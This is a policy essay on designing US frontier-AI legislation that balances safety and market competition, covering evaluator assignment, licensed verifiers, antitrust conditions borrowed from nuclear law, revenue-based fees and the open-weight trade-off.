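Government testing removes most of the fixed cost of compliance, and a fee based on revenue puts the rest mainly on the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers enough to cover the cost of its registry, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not specify how to divide that cost among them. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' work and might eventually replace them. A legislature would need to give that agency enough staff and money before relying on it.

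Until then, private evaluators will do much of the evaluation, and a developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping." It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and that highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned to AI developers, particularly in high-stakes cases." It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and requiring them to wait before taking a job in the industry.

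Evidence from another field supports this idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of an alternative. According to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs, the trial covered 473 plants, 233 of them under the new system. That system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and randomly checked their work. In the second year, it also paid them a bonus for accuracy.

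Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. An estimate of the chance that a model will escape is also hard to check, whereas a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions. The lesson about who pays auditors probably carries over to AI better than the lesson about checking their work.

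Random assignment should help smaller developers too, because a leading company could no longer hire the best evaluators by paying more. But few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and an evaluator sent to several rivals would learn secrets from each of them. The law would need strict confidentiality rules and perhaps a waiting period between assignments.

Anthropic has not yet adopted this model in practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a team from METR employee-like access and working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic chose all three. METR will publish its results, and evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (October 2026) questioned whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's October draft bill, meant to put the framework into practice, also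 let developers pay their own evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act also lets very large developers choose their verifier from those the government licenses. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable remedy. That gives it a reason to be strict. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. This also helps competition, because a verifier could accept a challenger's new method of making a model safe. But the verifier would first have to explain its own methods to the government, so a cautious official could still steer everyone toward the methods the leading companies use.

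### Competition duties as a condition of release

If the government has to approve a model, it can attach conditions to its approval. American nuclear law used licensing this way to protect competition for 35 years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress feared that the high cost of reactors would let large electric utilities monopolize nuclear power at the expense of smaller ones. From 1970, the nuclear regulator therefore had to review how each license application would affect competition. Under *42 USC 2135*, it could refuse the license, rescind it or attach conditions if it found a problem.

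Hom and Pittiglio (2007) report that the reviews led to antitrust conditions in about a quarter of the operating licenses then in force. Congress ended the reviews in 2005 but left the existing conditions in place. Carolina Power & Light had already called the reviews obsolete in comments summarized by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997), partly because another federal agency had opened the transmission lines to all generators. The company had an interest in ending the reviews, but its argument was sensible, since a general rule on access can do more than conditions negotiated one license at a time.

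An AI law could require a leading developer to sell access to its model on published terms and let users export their data, and could bar it from contracts that stop a cloud company from serving its rivals. The developer could then not use its approval to shut out the companies that depend on it. Narechania and Sitaraman favor several duties of this kind, but *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* does not address the best way to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, so Congress would have to attach the duties to registration. They would fit more naturally in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require approval.

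Combining the two goals could weaken safety if officials started bargaining with developers. A regulator might approve a doubtful model because its developer had promised generous access, or delay a safer version over a dispute about prices. Nuclear law left room for some bargaining because the regulator also had to consider the area's need for power. An AI law should therefore keep the safety decision separate from the competition decision and let safety fixes go ahead during a competition dispute.

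It would also help to have a competition authority judge how safety rules affect competition. Since 2020, Britain's competition authority has met with the regulators of communications, personal data and finance in a shared forum (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). An AI law could go further by letting the competition authority publish advice on any proposed safety rule and requiring the safety agency to respond within, say, 60 days. This would expose rules that favored the leading companies, with little risk to safety. A veto would be riskier because it could block an urgent rule.

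Competition authorities are open to political pressure too. According to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *After Live Nation Reveals Trump Role in DOJ Settlement* (2026), Representative Jamie Raskin introduced a bill in October to strengthen courts' scrutiny of federal antitrust settlements. When authorities publish their advice, outsiders can notice favoritism that a private settlement would hide.

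The same law could stop leaders from absorbing challengers through deals that escape ordinary merger review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a privately held large developer would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the last five years. That would reveal whether Amazon held such a stake, but not whether the developer had promised to use Amazon's cloud. Congress could require developers to also disclose large computing contracts and to report partnerships and acquisitions to the FTC in advance. Reviewers would need to allow for emergencies. If a developer with a dangerous model ran out of money, a quick sale to a careful rival might be safer than leaving the weights with a company that could no longer pay its security staff.

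### Who writes the standards, and for how long?

Reserved seats for workers and the public would make it harder for incumbents to turn their own practices into law. The FRONTIER Act would have developers follow "widely-accepted" industry practices, which in a young industry may simply mean the leaders' practices. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on verifiers' licenses. Later regulations would determine how these panels are formed and could reserve some seats for workers and the public. Anthropic's framework recommends that the government consult civil society when it reviews which developers the law covers, though this would give civil society less power than a vote would.

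Nurses or warehouse workers may know little about biological weapons, so giving them seats on every technical panel could slow the work without improving it. They would contribute more on how organizations fail, because employees often see that a company has ignored a procedure long before an auditor does. Public members would also need paid technical staff, or they would depend on the companies' experts.

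An expiry date can stop a rule from protecting incumbents long after its purpose has gone. For example, the June draft of the Great American AI Act limited preemption to three years, so states would have regained their powers if Congress had done nothing. But an expiry date on incident reporting would be a mistake, because opponents could end the reporting just by delaying a vote to renew it.

An independent office should study market entry before each renewal. It could count the developers just above and below each threshold, ask the founders of failed startups why they closed, and record how long each company waited for its tests. It should have the power to demand private figures, because otherwise it would mostly hear from companies with lobbyists.

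### One law, three companies

A hypothetical law could combine most of these choices. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would file basic reports, send the model to a public laboratory and pay 0.1% of its AI revenue into a common fund. The laboratory would have 30 days to test the model and could stop its release only if it found a serious danger. Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI would have further safety duties, including a security program and government-assigned evaluators. These duties would grow in proportion to spending and reach full strength at $3 billion. Companies with more than $10 billion in AI revenue would also have the competition duties.

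Suppose the basic reports cost a company $0.5 million a year, the full safety duties bring its own costs to $10 million, and the competition duties cost $15 million. The fund pays for the laboratory and the evaluators.

| | Leader | Challenger | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $60 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| AI spending | $40 billion | $950 million | $1.5 billion |
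| Payment to the fund | $60 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| The company's own safety work | $10 million | $0.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Competition duties | $15 million | None | None |
| Total | $85 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total as a share of AI spending | 0.21% | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| Share if each paid a flat $10 million instead | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The leader must publish its terms of access, let users take their data elsewhere, report its partnerships and admit evaluators it did not choose. It also pays almost all the cost of the fund, so the legislature should set the laboratory's budget separately. Otherwise the laboratory would lose most of its income whenever the leader's revenue fell, and might hesitate to stop the leader's products.

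The challenger sits just under the $1 billion threshold. If it raises its spending to $1.05 billion, its own safety work costs about $240,000 more a year, compared with $9.5 million more under a cliff. Delay is a larger concern, because if the challenger has borrowed $950 million at 10%, a 30-day wait costs $7.8 million in interest, nearly nine times its other costs under the law. It could shorten the wait by starting its tests before training ends. But the challenger has no outside evaluators, so it might handle a dangerous model carelessly inside the company without anyone noticing.

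The open-weight developer pays little but could lose the most. Suppose the laboratory removes the model's safeguards, as any user could after downloading it, and finds that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. The developer would then be allowed to offer it only through controlled servers. It would have to rent those servers, probably from a company that owns or finances a competitor, and it would lose its main difference from other developers, the open release of its weights. The leader would not have this problem with an equally capable model, because it never planned to release the weights.

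### Where the two aims conflict

In that last case, safety and competition do conflict. Fee scales and exemptions can't remove the conflict, because competitors benefit from being able to download and keep an open-weight model, and that also makes the model impossible to recall. A legislature has to decide how dangerous a model must be before its developer may not publish the weights, and wherever it sets that threshold, it will give up either some safety or some competition.

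Other forms of access conflict less with security. A rival can use a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. But a customer can use that interface to copy the model by distillation, so an equal-access rule needs an exception for suspected copying. A leading developer could abuse the exception to cut off a promising rival. The law could require the developer to show its evidence to the competition authority within a few days and restore access if the evidence is weak. Anthropic's framework would also require outsiders with privileged access to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of that access. This requirement is reasonable, but a large firm such as Accenture could meet it more easily than a five-person startup.

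A law that encourages entry may also increase the number of companies with dangerous systems. One compromise is to make entry easy for companies that build applications or less capable models, and to apply the same strict tests to every company building frontier models. An extra company in the first group adds little catastrophic risk. Antimonopoly lawyers could fairly object that this leaves the most powerful part of the industry to the companies already there. The compromise will also weaken with time, because a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today may cost $50 million in a few years.

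The third conflict is over who is in charge. Ritchie and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a single flexible regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain. The British government had acknowledged that relying on several regulators could produce contradictory rules and unnecessary burdens. Technical experts are also scarce, so spreading them across five agencies could leave all five weak. But a single regulator is easier to control, since the industry has only one office to influence and a minister has only one official to replace.

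The FRONTIER Act would mostly concentrate authority. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but if the commerce secretary made a mistake, other federal agencies could not act on those grounds. A reasonable division would be one expert safety agency, a separate competition authority, and courts that review both. The nuclear example supports this separation, since competition policy for electricity eventually came from an agency that regulated the market, not the reactors.

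### Who would support such a law?

Legislators in Congress have so far addressed safety and competition in separate bills. In June, Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on competition among online platforms, separately from the safety bills (Roll Call, *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the latest proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, does not address market structure either. Its five principles for legislation cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development.

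Reactions to the separate parts of such a law give some idea of what could win support. Safety advocates such as Hashim prefer the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft, mainly because the act's checks are stronger. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited civil society advocates with helping to improve the bill, but he did not say which groups or whether they now endorse it. Progressives and some employees of AI companies have both backed the text of the Sanders–Casar bill, though they agree there on stopping dangerous development, not on rules to protect smaller companies.

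The two camps could probably agree most easily on how federal law should treat the states. Anthropic's June framework says Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's own toughest proposals. Even then, it says, states should keep their powers over other AI issues, and complying with federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law. Progressive critics want much the same protections, and safety advocates attacked the October draft partly for falling short of them. Independent evaluators and whistleblower protections should also appeal to both camps.

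Duties to share access would be harder to agree on, because some safety advocates prefer fewer frontier developers. Separation would be harder still, because it would remove the cloud companies' reason to finance the developers that safety advocates trust most. A first bill could leave both out and still include public testing, assigned evaluators, gradual thresholds and a study of market entry.
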